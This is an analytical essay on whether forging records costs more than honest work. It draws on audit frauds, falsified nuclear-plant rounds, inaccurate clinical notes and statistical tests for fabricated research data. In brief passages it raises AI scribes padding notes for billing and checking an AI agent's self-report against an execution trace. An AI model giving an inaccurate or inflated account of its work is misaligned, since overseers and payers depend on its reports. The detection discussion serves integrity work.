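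The SEC's Inspector General investigated why the agency had missed the fraud despite repeated complaints and several examinations. His 2009 report criticised SEC staff for never verifying the trades with an independent third party, although a simple inquiry could have revealed that Madoff was not trading on the scale he claimed. Madoff told the Inspector General that he had given investigators his DTC account number in 2006 and expected them to call the depository and discover the fraud, but that they never called. Madoff's software could print a false DTC report for a visitor to his office, but it could not change what DTC would tell someone who asked directly.

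The scandal at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, shows that forgers managed without computers. In 1938 it emerged that the company's president, a convicted swindler living under the name F. Donald Coster, had invented much of its trade in raw drugs with the help of three brothers. They forged orders, invoices and shipping papers for goods that did not exist. The company's treasurer became suspicious and discovered that credit reports on a supposed trading partner had not come from the credit agency named on them.

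McKesson's auditors had relied on the company's papers. They had not inspected the stock or written to the customers who supposedly owed the company money, and professional rules at the time did not require them to. A few people with typewriters had forged the records, and in 1939 the American accounting profession responded by making both checks standard practice.

### What auditing standards assumed

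Even after these reforms, auditors accepted most documents without authenticating them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defended this in 1975 by pointing out that there is always more to check. An auditor can verify the signature on a confirmation, then the signer's authority, then the signature of whoever vouches for that authority. Each step costs money and none brings certainty, so an auditor without grounds for suspicion eventually has to stop and accept the documents.

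This argument depends on what checking costs the auditor and on forgery being fairly uncommon, not on forgery taking a lot of work. The institute's committee acknowledged that a client's own forms were relatively easy to falsify, since the client had a supply of blank ones.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose auditing standards are used in many countries, stated the presumption explicitly in the older version of ISA 240, its standard on fraud, under which "the auditor may accept records and documents as genuine" unless there is reason to believe otherwise. A revision published in July 2025 deletes that sentence. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for many companies the 2027 financial year will be the first audited under it.

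The deletion was one of several changes intended to make auditors more sceptical, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff document. The deleted sentence had led into a duty to investigate suspicious documents, and the board thought the paragraph should focus on that duty. Accounting firms objected that the change might seem to give auditors a new responsibility to authenticate documents. Regulators generally wanted the board to go further.

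The reason given was not that AI had made forgery easier. Some commenters thought the draft said too little about fraud risks from companies' growing use of new technology, including generative AI. The IAASB replied that it had kept its references to technology broad so that they would not go out of date.

Auditors must still investigate further if something makes them believe a document may not be authentic, but they do not have to carry out procedures designed to find such documents. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the standard, lists possible next steps, such as confirming directly with a third party, asking an expert, or using software that tests authenticity. The older standard already required this investigation, so on this point the revision only withdraws a permission.

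The same edition lists warning signs that could trigger an investigation. Many are mistakes in producing the document, such as duplicated serial numbers, unexpected logos, changes of font, and an electronic file edited after its supposed completion date. Programs can already produce convincing receipts, and one that filled in a company's genuine template would avoid many of these mistakes. Other signs concern content, such as implausible prices or repayment terms, and require some knowledge of the business. They should remain useful for longer, although a forger who knows the business can avoid them too.

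The old wording also survives in ISA 200, the standard that sets out the general aims of an audit. In April 2026 the Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB's work, noted concerns that keeping it there left doubt about how sceptical auditors should be (PIOB 2026). Auditors had failed to deal properly with falsified documents in some major scandals, and the board thought people now expected audits to include some procedures for that risk.

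In August the IAASB (2026) released drafts of three more revised standards for public comment. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board, explains that the proposals would remove the presumption's wording from ISA 200. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information instead of only considering it. Authenticity would be one of the qualities to weigh, though auditors still would not need to consider it for every document. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards. They would take effect roughly 18 months after approval, so the presumption could formally last until about the middle of 2029.

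Another proposal in the same package would drop the current rule that auditors must directly test every significant type of transaction and balance, however low they judge the risk of error or fraud to be. The stated reason is that auditors now assess risks more rigorously, and the drafts would add a further review of whether the evidence is sufficient. Equity Funding gives reason to worry about this change, because its fraud flourished where auditors saw little reason to look. They did not expect an insurer to invent policies.

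The IAASB is also revising its rules on checking stock and its standard on confirmations, the final version of which is due in early 2028. The AUASB's *Minutes* (2026) record that in June 2026 members of the Australian board were concerned that auditors might rely on a confirmation from an outside warehouse without enough safeguards. A letter from a warehouse is weaker evidence than the stock count that the profession adopted after McKesson, especially if the client can influence the warehouse or give the auditor a false address.

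### Labour, cash and other people's files

Equity Funding is a clear counterexample to the strong version of the claim, because inventing policies took much less work than selling real ones, and the invented ones passed its audits for several years. A defender could reply that the checks were poor. The institute's committee lent this some support when it concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have offered a reasonable chance of discovering the fraud. But the committee represented the auditors' own professional body, was judging in hindsight, and did not establish which procedures the company's auditors had followed. In 1975 a jury convicted three accountants involved with Equity Funding.

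Better checks would still not have supported the strong version of the claim. The committee recommended writing to borrowers, inspecting securities and tracing premiums to actual payments. Extra paperwork would not have been enough to pass these checks, because the company would have needed more accomplices, real money or real bonds.

| What Equity Funding had to supply | What it took at the time | What software that writes documents would save |
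|---|---|---|
| False totals for loans | A few journal entries | Very little |
| A year of plausible journals | A computer run, or an enormous amount of clerical work | Almost everything |
| Files for the policies auditors picked | Staff time for each file | Almost everything |
| A reply from the Chicago bank | A rented office, an accomplice and a wrong address | Only the writing of the letter |
| Premiums for reinsurers and taxes for states | Cash every year | Nothing |

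The evidence supports the weak version better, because creating journals and files that agreed did take more work as the false business grew. But the relevant number is how many records auditors compare, and at Equity Funding they missed even the disagreement between the two subsidiaries' records. With AI, a forger could remove such a disagreement with little work.

The three cases fit the rival view better than any version of the claim. On that view, the hard part is getting a false entry into someone else's records. Madoff could not alter DTC's books, and Equity Funding never got its imaginary bonds into the real bank's records. The Chicago office also shows that this protection does little if the client controls how the auditor's question is delivered.

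The middle version is difficult to judge from scandals. Equity Funding's managers evidently thought that fraud was worth the labour, cash and risk, but other managers may have considered something similar and decided it was too much trouble, leaving nothing to investigate. Undiscovered frauds are missing too, and those may have been smaller, better forged, or known to fewer people. Known frauds are therefore a selected sample, which is enough to disprove the claim that forging always costs more than honest work but does not show how many people the labour of forgery deterred.

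## Inspection logs and medical notes that were always cheap to falsify

Equity Funding's staff had to produce false journals and files, but a technician who skips an inspection only has to write "satisfactory". That takes seconds, while the inspection may take 15 minutes to an hour. If people kept honest records only because forgery took more work, nobody could ever have trusted such a log, with or without AI.

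### The door cards at Seabrook

Operators at nuclear power plants walk set routes each shift to read gauges and look for leaks or failing equipment, and they record what they find in a log. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, cannot watch them do this.

On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire checked his staff's work by comparing one operator's log with the security department's computer records of whose key card had opened which door. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against several areas, but according to the door records he had not entered some of them. *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a notice the NRC sent to every reactor licence holder that April, describes the case.

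A review team appointed by Seabrook's owner interviewed staff and examined security and operations logs going back to the start of the plant's full-power licence. The team found further discrepancies. Some broke the technical specifications, which are binding conditions of the licence, and some involved operators licensed by the NRC.

Other plants then made similar checks. At Millstone in Connecticut, several equipment operators had logged rounds they had not completed, and the company extended its check to all equipment operators. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, random comparisons of door records with operators' rounds exposed several more, though none of the false records concerned technical specifications. Random checks at Haddam Neck, also in Connecticut, had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice. At least one person at the three plants with false logs lost his job, several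 resigned, and the companies suspended several others.

The notice also covers a different kind of false record. In January 1992, two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia tested part of the instrumentation that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. They did not follow the procedure properly and then made up the data for the calibration sheet. The company reported this to the NRC, which did not explain how it had come to light. Door records would have been little help, because they show only whether technicians entered the room, not whether the readings were real.

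Most inspections find nothing wrong, so an entry of "SAT" is usually true even if nobody has looked at the equipment. Seabrook's log therefore did not expose the operator. Numbers are not much harder to invent. In *Nuclear Plant Fined $145,000 for "Gun-Decked Logs"*, Paradies (2018) recalls that US Navy sailors who falsified logs usually copied the previous hour's readings, perhaps with slight changes. Entries copied this way agree with the rest of the log.

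Waiting for a breakdown to contradict the log is also a slow way to catch an operator who falsifies it. If one round in a thousand would reveal a fault, an operator who skips 100 rounds has less than a 10 per cent chance of missing one.

The door system, like a tamper-resistant camera or a truck's automatic log, made a record that the person being checked did not write. An operator who walks his route adds to that record without extra effort. If he wants to fake his readings and expects somebody to compare the two records, he has to walk to every door or find a colleague to carry his card there. Forging the log then takes most of the walk instead of a few seconds, so skipping the readings at the end saves him little.

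This nearly supports the strong version in the case of the walking, but the extra effort needed to fake it comes from a machine that the operator does not control. A rule requiring longer or neater log entries would not have had the same effect, and AI could now meet such a rule in seconds.

### Rounds that nobody could finish

The NRC then had inspectors check the accuracy of logs at plants across the country. They found at least one mismatch between door records and logs at about 30 sites, according to the NRC's October 1993 letter, *Verification of Plant Records*. The people responsible included contractors on fire patrol and technicians who monitored radiation, as well as operators.

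That figure is hard to interpret because a site with one mismatch counts the same as a site with a hundred. Some plants also had more card-controlled doors than others, and some companies checked many more entries once they had found a problem. Not every mismatch was a lie, because some operators believed their signature meant only that somebody had done the round.

Companies also found operators finishing rounds much faster than managers expected. When a shift required several rounds, the first was generally rigorous and the second much less so. An operator who hurries through every room still leaves complete door records.

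At one plant, managers found that operators could not reasonably complete the required rounds in the time allowed, partly because they repeatedly had to put on and take off protective clothing at the edges of contaminated areas. A bigger penalty for false entries would not have given them more time. They could have left part of the log blank, but that would have prompted questions that a false entry would not. A log that showed every round as complete also hid the problem from the managers who could have changed the schedule.

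The agency sent violation notices to the companies concerned but fined none of them. The NRC (1993) explained in a press release that the companies had found the violations themselves or in audits that followed the 1992 notice, and had already disciplined the people involved. In the deterrence condition, this leniency lowers the penalty but may raise the chance of detection, because a company that expects a fine for every mismatch has a good reason not to compare its logs with its door records.

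### Five and a half years of invented fire patrols

When fire protection equipment in part of a nuclear plant is out of order, the plant may have to send someone round every hour to look for fire. At the San Onofre plant in California, two contract workers on each shift patrolled separate routes and signed sheets giving the time of each visit. One of these workers had been there for about 20 years and trained newcomers. She skipped most of her patrols from May 2001 to December 2006 and filled in the sheets anyway, according to the NRC's investigation report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2007).

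A patrol took only about 15 minutes, according to her supervisor, who could not understand why she had risked her job to avoid it. Nobody reviewed the sheets, so she could make up the times. Deceiving the colleague on her shift took more effort. She would pretend to start her patrol, then meet him two hours later to swap routes. He grew suspicious after about three months in the job, because he sometimes came back from his own patrol and found her still in the office. He began to notice which way her hard hat and clipboard were facing, and assumed she had been out if they had moved.

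The scheme ended on 28 December 2006, when a supervisor who had been in his post for about two weeks came in early and waited in a room at the end of her route, but she never arrived. Her sheets showed hourly patrols from 00:13 to 07:16, but the security system had recorded only her arrival at 23:44 and her departure at 07:54.

The security department had held data like this all along. When the company later sampled one of her shifts from each of the first 33 months, it found that she had failed to make the required rounds on 22 of them. A single comparison during that period would have had a two-in-three chance of exposing her, and two on separate dates nearly a nine-in-ten chance. For the next three years, the company found discrepancies in 32 of the 36 months.

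The middle version of the claim depends on how likely detection is, and detection was very unlikely here. Skipping all eight patrols saved her about two hours a shift. If she worked 200 shifts a year, the company took about 1,100 shifts to catch her. If dismissal cost her a year's pay, or 2,000 hours of work, that loss averages about 1.8 hours per shift, slightly less than she saved. These figures are rough, and she may never have thought about it this way, but they suggest how a severe penalty can fail to deter falsification when checks are rare. A federal prosecutor declined to take up the case.

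Until March 2001, patrols had to scan a bar code in every room. The plant then dropped that requirement and relied on the signed sheets. At about the same time, responsibility for observing the patrols passed from the contractor to the plant's fire department. According to her supervisor, she stopped patrolling about a month later. The timing suggests that the scanner had helped keep her honest, although the change in supervision may have mattered as much.

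The company compared many of her colleagues' sheets from 2004 to 2006 with the door data and found no discrepancies. They could have invented patrols as easily as she did, and nobody was checking them either. Something other than the difficulty of forging records kept them honest, perhaps conscience, habit or fear of dismissal.

### Thirteen operators and a yellow placard

Electronic logs did not prevent falsification. From August to October 2016, at least 13 operators at Vogtle recorded equipment checks and area inspections that they had not completed. Technicians at the same plant had invented calibration data in 1992. NRC (2018) announced a proposed fine of $145,000, about $11,000 per operator. The company, not the operators, had to pay the fine, though it also disciplined them.

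The operators had filled in data for specific areas "without actually entering those areas", according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. The agency discovered the violations during an inspection but did not say publicly what evidence revealed them. It knew of no fault that the operators had missed, so the condition of the equipment probably gave nobody a reason to doubt the log.

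In September 2019, a manager at River Bend in Louisiana tested whether operators were looking at the panels on their rounds, which door records could not have shown. He stuck a bright yellow placard on an alarm panel they had to check. An experienced operator and a trainee came through together. The experienced operator pointed towards three panels, looked the other way and called out their numbers. The trainee assumed his colleague had checked them and entered all three as satisfactory on a handheld device. Neither man noticed the placard, according to the NRC's *River Bend Station* (2021).

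The trainee's record was false, but he may have believed what he entered. The placard worked because the manager knew something about the panel that an operator could learn only by looking at it. The test cost almost nothing, and an operator could not pass it by writing a better log. It would work less well a second time if the operators started looking for placards instead of reading the panels.

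In the same letter to the plant, the NRC reported a separate investigation into a forgery that took more work. In 2018, an examiner at River Bend believed he had lost part of a technician's written test. He made an unauthorised copy, filled in the answers himself and got the technician to sign a new cover sheet. The senior inspector who marked the tests noticed a discrepancy during his normal review. This suggests careful reading can catch some forgeries without an independent record, particularly when the forger has to imitate someone else's work.

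In the log cases where the NRC explained how the falsification was discovered, the evidence came from a door system, a supervisor standing in a room, or a placard. This supports the rival view that the hard part of forgery is controlling records that somebody else keeps. However, these cases don't compare detection methods fairly, because managers who check logs against door records will catch operators who never entered a room but miss those who entered every room without inspecting anything.

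Nobody can estimate from these cases how many false entries went unseen. Even a clean result like Haddam Neck's doesn't rule out false entries. If a plant checks 50 randomly chosen rounds and finds no mismatch, as many as 6 per cent of its rounds could still be false without making that result very surprising.

### What doctors wrote and what they did

Hospitals usually have no equivalent of the door record for what happens between a doctor and a patient, so Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) created one for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. Between 2016 and 2018, their observers followed fully licensed trainee emergency doctors at two American hospitals. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who had to pass a video test on recognising the steps of a physical examination.

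The researchers told the doctors that the study was about how doctors spend their time. Two recorders in the room captured the conversation, while the observers ticked off each part of the physical examination on a checklist. The researchers then compared the recordings and checklists with the final notes. The people who extracted information from the notes did not see the observations, and vice versa.

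Twelve doctors took part, but three withdrew their data over privacy concerns after learning the study's real purpose, leaving nine doctors and 180 patients. If those three kept less accurate notes than the others, the published results overstate the accuracy of the notes, but there is no way to tell.

The comparison included the review of systems, in which a doctor asks about symptoms in one part of the body after another. In the typical note, the doctor claimed to have covered 14 systems, while the recordings confirmed five. Across all the notes, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5 per cent. In more than half of the notes, the doctor used a phrase such as "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that assumption, the share confirmed rises to 54.2 per cent.

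For the physical examination, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 systems, or 53.2 per cent. The researchers had already excluded statements that no observer could check, such as a remark that the patient was breathing easily. If a question could belong to more than one system, they assigned it in the way that most favoured the doctor.

Doctors mostly left out examinations that had little to do with the patient's complaint. The table gives the number of documented examinations that observers could not confirm.

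| Reason for the visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, genitals and urinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or urinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

A patient with stomach pain seldom needs an ear examination, so most of these false entries were probably harmless. But another doctor reading the note cannot tell which entries describe something that happened.

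The study was small, and all nine doctors came from one training programme. Observers may have missed quick examinations or a doctor's later return to the bedside, which would make the notes look less accurate than they were. But each doctor behaved similarly at both hospitals, which suggests that individual habits mattered more than local conditions.

### When the false note is the default

Electronic records made such notes easy to write. A template can fill in a complete set of normal findings, and the doctor then changes whatever was abnormal. Doctors can also copy text from an earlier note, or use a shortcut that expands into a paragraph. Berdahl and colleagues suspected that automatic text caused much of the inaccuracy, but could not measure its effect.

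Even after the examination is over, a template can make a false record easier to produce than an accurate one. A doctor who examined five systems has to delete the lines about the others to make the note accurate, but leaving them in takes no effort. A typical note in the study listed nine systems that the doctor hadn't asked about. If each took 15 seconds, asking about them would have added two and a quarter minutes to a typical encounter of 6.6 minutes.

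In 1995, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, introduced guidelines that tied payment to documentation and so rewarded longer notes. To bill for the most thorough kind of visit, a doctor generally had to document asking about at least ten body systems and examining eight. Doctors could cover the systems without symptoms in one phrase, as long as they had asked about them. The typical note in Berdahl and colleagues' study listed eight examined systems, which matches the billing requirement. This suggests that money may have influenced the notes, but the researchers did not collect billing codes and could not show that it did.

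Since January 2021, the payment level for office visits has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent that day. Doctors must still take whatever history and do whatever examination the case requires, but writing more about them no longer raises the payment. UCLA Health, in *Half of content in physicians notes may be inaccurate study finds*, suggested extending the change to emergency departments. That happened in 2023, except that time spent does not affect the payment level there.

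In Lacker and Weinberg's model, a payment cannot depend on a report that costs nothing to falsify. CMS acted roughly in line with the model when it stopped paying for the part of the note that was easiest to pad. The new rules still rely on reports, but some of these are easier to verify. A blood test leaves a record at the laboratory, and a prescription leaves one at the pharmacy. CMS still relies largely on the doctor's word for the number of problems the doctor considered and the minutes spent on them.

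AI scribes are programs that draft a note from the audio of a consultation for the doctor to correct and sign. They could make notes more accurate, because they start from what people said instead of from a page of normal findings. But a microphone can't detect a silent examination. Berdahl and colleagues could check the doctors' questions from recordings, but needed people in the room to check the physical examinations. Audio of a doctor saying "abdomen soft" doesn't show whether the doctor touched the patient, and if the software fills gaps from a template, the note will again include normal findings that the doctor may not have checked.

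Having another party write the note is not enough to make it independent. In the study, doctors could edit whatever the human scribes wrote, as they can with software. Scribes helped with nearly all the notes at one hospital and none at the other. Recordings confirmed 36.7 per cent of the documented review of systems with scribes and 40.1 per cent without. Observers confirmed 53.6 per cent of the documented physical examination with scribes and 52.8 per cent without. Other differences between the hospitals could have hidden a benefit from the scribes.

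AI scribes could also raise bills under the new rules by listing more of the problems discussed and recording the reasoning behind each decision. Some of these additions would document real work that doctors used to leave out of their notes, but others could be padding, such as an old complaint mentioned in passing that the software lists as a problem the doctor dealt with. Average bills would rise in both cases, so billing data alone cannot distinguish them.

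Comparing a doctor's note with the recording of the visit could often show whether the note is accurate, as long as the doctor cannot alter the recording. Some scribe services delete the audio soon after drafting the note, which protects patients' privacy but destroys the best evidence of what people said. Asking doctors for more detailed notes would not help, because the software would write the extra detail too. An insurer worried about padding could instead ask clinics to keep a random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, for an outside reviewer to compare with the notes. A reviewer could similarly check an AI agent's account of its own work against an execution trace.

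## Experiments on people who fabricate data

Most scientists work without a door system or an observer in the room, so a reader who doubts a published result may have only its numbers to check. Genuine measurements vary by chance, and a forger has to imitate that variation. If imitating it took more effort than measuring, the strong version of the claim would hold at least for papers whose readers test the numbers.

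### Haldane's three orders of faking

J. B. S. Haldane's remark that the disorder of nature is hard to imitate comes from a satirical guide to faking results that he wrote in 1941. A blog post, The Longest Now's *J. B. S. Haldane on Statistical Fraud* (2012), reproduces it. In the guide, a dishonest biologist asks a corrupt mathematician how to invent the results of a breeding experiment. The mathematician's advice relies on χ² (chi-square), a measure of how far counts lie from their expected values:

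χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose half the mice in a cross should be black, and the biologist claims to have bred 500 mice in 20 families of 25. Reporting exactly 250 black mice might look suspicious, so he reports 260. The black and white mice then each contribute 10²/250 = 0.4 to χ², for a total of 0.8. Chance alone gives an average of 1, so the total looks natural. Haldane called this first-order faking.

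The biologist must also divide his 260 black mice among the families. If he puts 13 in each, every family has a χ² of 0.04, and the 20 values add up to 0.8. Real breeding would give a total of about 20. A family of 25 splits as evenly as 13 to 12 only 31 per cent of the time, and the chance that all 20 families do so is about one in 15 billion. Second-order faking means making the families differ from one another as much as they would by chance.

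The forger could report 15 black mice in 12 families and 10 in the other eight. The total is still 260, every family has a χ² of exactly 1, and the sum is exactly the expected 20. But every family is now the same moderate distance from an even split. In third-order faking, the forger also gives these differences a natural distribution, with many small ones and a few large ones. An honest set of 20 families has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one as lopsided as 19 to 6. Haldane imagined a biologist explaining such a family away by recalling that the cage door had seemed loose.

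Haldane's real example was Moewus, a researcher in Berlin whose reported counts of algae agreed very closely with theory. If everyone on Earth had repeated the work monthly for a trillion years, they might have expected one fit as good.

Haldane's mathematician recommends breeding a few animals first, to check that the hypothesis is roughly right. He also tells the biologist not to worry much about the higher orders, because hardly any examiner except Haldane or the statistician R. A. Fisher would notice. Haldane did not say that faking well is more trouble than doing the experiment, but this advice supports the weak version of the claim, since the forger's work grows with the number of things an examiner checks.

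The mathematician T. W. Körner, who reprinted the essay in a textbook, thought that computers had ended even this protection. He wrote that higher-order faking had once required a lot of computation, and that the cheaters had now won the statistical war. A spreadsheet that simulates 25 coin tosses for each family satisfies all three orders, even if its user has never heard of χ². Nobody ever managed to repeat Moewus's experiments, and Körner thought the prospect of someone repeating an experiment might still deter fraud in physics and biology.

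### The last digit

A forger without a computer has to make up numbers, and people tend to do this in habitual ways. *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, describes a test based on these habits. If a scientist measures the radioactivity of a sample three times, a counter might show 5179, 5118 and 5134. The last digits have no biological meaning, so in a long series of counts each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. A forger concentrates on the leading digits, which have to support the result, and gives the last ones little thought.

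Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, tested whether people could do better if they tried. They asked subjects to invent random three-digit lottery numbers and collected 8,280 digits. Many subjects could not produce an even spread. Overall, subjects chose 1 most often, then 2 and 3, and 5 least often. They did best in the leftmost place, but success in one place did not predict success in another. A forger who knew about the test might therefore still fail it unaided.

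In one misconduct case, ORI's investigators compared two sets of counts from the same notebook. Printed tapes from the counter supported one set. The other set supposedly came from radioactive spots that the scientist had cut out of a sheet and put in the counter, but the spots were still on the sheet. The last digits of these false counts differed significantly from an even spread, while those of the genuine counts did not. The scientist accepted a three-year exclusion from federal funding. In another case, investigators found the same difference between the columns of a published table that were supported by notebook data and one column that was not.

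The uncut spots were stronger evidence than the digits because they showed that the counts could not have taken place. The digit test also needs many numbers. Suppose a forger writes 200 counts in which 5 and 8 each appear eight times as the last digit, and every other digit appears 23 times. Each digit would be expected 20 times, so χ² is 18, a value that digits from genuine counts would exceed less than one time in 20. With 100 counts in the same proportions, χ² would be 9, which is unremarkable.

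A checker can spot some digit patterns without statistics, but still has to look for them. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), AI agents reviewed a manuscript whose experimental results all ended in the same decimal digit. Almost all the agents missed the pattern and criticised smaller faults instead.

### Paying psychologists to invent data

Known frauds can show that a test sometimes works, but not how often it would catch an unknown one. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) describes two experiments designed to find out. Hartgerink had a personal interest in the question because he had been a research assistant to Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who confessed to years of fabrication, and had suspected nothing.

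For the first experiment, Hartgerink's team emailed 1,000 psychology researchers, nearly all with some link to the United States, and received 39 sets of invented results. Participants could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose fakes were hardest to detect could win $50 more. Each participant invented means and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, each with 100 imaginary subjects. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. A spreadsheet showed participants immediately whether their numbers gave the required result, which was an effect of the anchor but no effect of sex. The team compared the fakes with 36 genuine sets from Many Labs, a project in which laboratories repeated the same experiments.

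The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's letters if the word itself names a different colour. Twenty-eight researchers, mostly recruited from Dutch universities, each invented data for 25 individual subjects, 100 numbers in all. Each received €100, and the best three received another €100. They could take as long as they liked, and were then interviewed about their methods. Nineteen used random-number generators, and some started from genuine data that other researchers had published. Their data were compared with 21 genuine sets from a later Many Labs project.

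The table shows how well each test separated fake data sets from genuine ones. A score is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the test examined | Anchoring | Stroop |
|---|---|---|
| Whether results for absent effects were too neat | 0.50 and 0.52 | – |
| Last digits | – | 0.38 to 0.51 |
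| First digits | – | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Variation among standard deviations, with all conditions pooled | 0.26 and 0.54 | – |
| Variation among standard deviations, with conditions kept separate | 0.76 and 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Correlations between variables | – | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Size of the claimed effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |

The last-digit test, which was so persuasive in ORI's cases, failed here. At best it flagged two of the 28 fake datasets, along with two of the 21 genuine ones. The first-digit test relies on Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of numbers start with 1 and under 5 per cent start with 9. The law applies to quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, such as populations, but response times mostly fall within a much narrower range. Three of the first-digit test's four scores were far below 0.5 because the fakes followed Benford's law more closely than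 the genuine data did.

These psychologists did not make absent effects look too neat, although Haldane would have expected forgers to. For the effect of sex, the test flagged 12 of the 39 fake sets and 6 of the 36 genuine ones, and its score was exactly what guessing would give.

The results also depended heavily on assumptions about the data. One version of the variation test assumed that guesses about the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day would vary equally, and it flagged all 75 sets, genuine and false. When the team kept the conditions separate, the test flagged nine fakes and no genuine sets. That result is useful to an investigator, but 30 of the 39 fakes still passed.

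The perfect score for Stroop data needs similar caution. The variation test ranked every fake as more suspicious than every genuine set, but by the usual standard of statistical significance it would have flagged the genuine sets too. The test could separate the two only because the team had 21 genuine sets for comparison.

The size of the effect was the simplest useful clue. People who invented data tended to exaggerate the effect, and only three of the 28 false Stroop effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. Comparing an effect with genuine results is a check of external consistency, because the forger does not control what other laboratories find. However, a forger can read those laboratories' results as easily as a checker can, and claiming a smaller effect takes no extra labour. In the anchoring experiment, effect size was a weaker clue against the 11 people who had used random-number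 generators (average score 0.60) than against the other 28 (0.80). The Stroop experiment showed no such difference, and both comparisons involve small groups of people who chose their own methods.

Neither experiment recorded how long the fabrication took, so the time spent forging can't be compared directly with the time honest work would take. The Stroop forgers were paid €100, with the chance of a bonus. If a genuine session takes 15 minutes, testing 25 subjects takes more than six hours, not counting the time needed to find them. The volunteers may have been people who found the task unusually easy, and they risked no punishment. Even so, it is hard to see how inventing 100 numbers with a spreadsheet could have taken most of them longer than running the experiment.

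### What happened with real retractions

Volunteers may not fabricate data the way people do when their careers depend on it. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, therefore tried several tests on 70 psychology papers retracted for fabrication or falsification, and compared these papers with 366 similar ones that had not been retracted.

Effect size was again the best clue. The typical difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. Crone had enough data to compare 36 retracted papers individually with their own controls, and the test flagged 19 of them. A test for suspicious patterns of p-values flagged none of the retracted papers and 3 per cent of the controls.

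Crone also tried GRIM, which checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a mean of 3.47 is impossible. In the retracted papers, 98.0 per cent of means passed, compared with 98.5 per cent in the controls. GRIMMER, a similar test for standard deviations, also showed almost no difference. Crone often had to estimate the size of each group, so he may have missed some impossible figures.

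Software that recalculates p-values found errors in 5.9 per cent of the retracted papers' statistical tests and 9.3 per cent of the controls', counting only errors that did not change the conclusion, so the fraudulent papers were slightly more consistent internally. Crone suggested that forgers might take extra care to avoid suspicion. A forger who starts from the desired result may also have fewer awkward figures to report. Either way, consistent arithmetic is not a good reason to trust that a paper is free of fraud.

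Like the accounting scandals, Crone's sample of frauds could include only those that had been discovered. Implausibly large effects may have helped to expose them, and some undetected forgers who claimed modest effects may be among the controls.

Screening every paper could also flag more honest data sets than fake ones. Suppose a journal tests 1,000 data sets, 20 of them fake, with a method that catches every fake and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 20 fakes and 49 honest sets, so only 29 per cent of the flagged sets would be fake. Hartgerink used this calculation to argue that statistical tests alone should not decide whether somebody committed fraud.

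### Mileages from a spreadsheet

A 2012 paper reported that people give more honest information if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. One of its experiments used odometer readings from 13,488 customers of an American car insurer. In 2020, the same researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate the paper's laboratory results, and they posted the original data online. A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and worked with Data Colada, a blog on research methods, which published their evidence of fabrication in 2021.

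The insurer had an earlier reading for each car, and the difference between the two readings gave the miles driven. Most people drive a moderate amount, and a few drive very little or very far. But in the file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. The file showed 1,339 customers who had driven the first car on their policy between 45,000 and 50,000 miles, and none who had driven it more than 50,000. A spreadsheet formula that picks a random number between 0 and 50,000 would produce this pattern.

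The last digits were also evidence that the later readings were false. People often round when they write a mileage by hand, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, but the later readings showed no rounding. ORI's last-digit test flags unevenly distributed digits because people who invent numbers favour some digits over others. Here the false readings had evenly distributed last digits, so a checker who applied the test mechanically would have passed them and flagged the genuine ones.

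Many of the earlier readings were false as well. Of those for the first car, 6,744 were in the font Calibri and 6,744 were in Cambria. Customers' rows in Cambria closely matched rows in Calibri. In all 22 matched pairs with four cars, each reading in the Cambria row was higher than its counterpart in the Calibri row by less than 1,000 miles. Data Colada concluded that somebody had copied the genuine rows and added random numbers to disguise the copies. It was impossible to tell from the data who had done it.

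Sending forms to thousands of customers and entering their answers takes an insurer considerable work, while two short formulas could fill in the false readings in minutes. The random numbers even had the irregularity that Haldane thought people found hard to imitate, though with the wrong distribution. Avoiding that mistake would have required a few more formulas and some knowledge of how people drive and round their readings. Such knowledge is also getting easier to obtain, since consumer AI reduces the expertise needed to invent convincing measurements, according to *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026).

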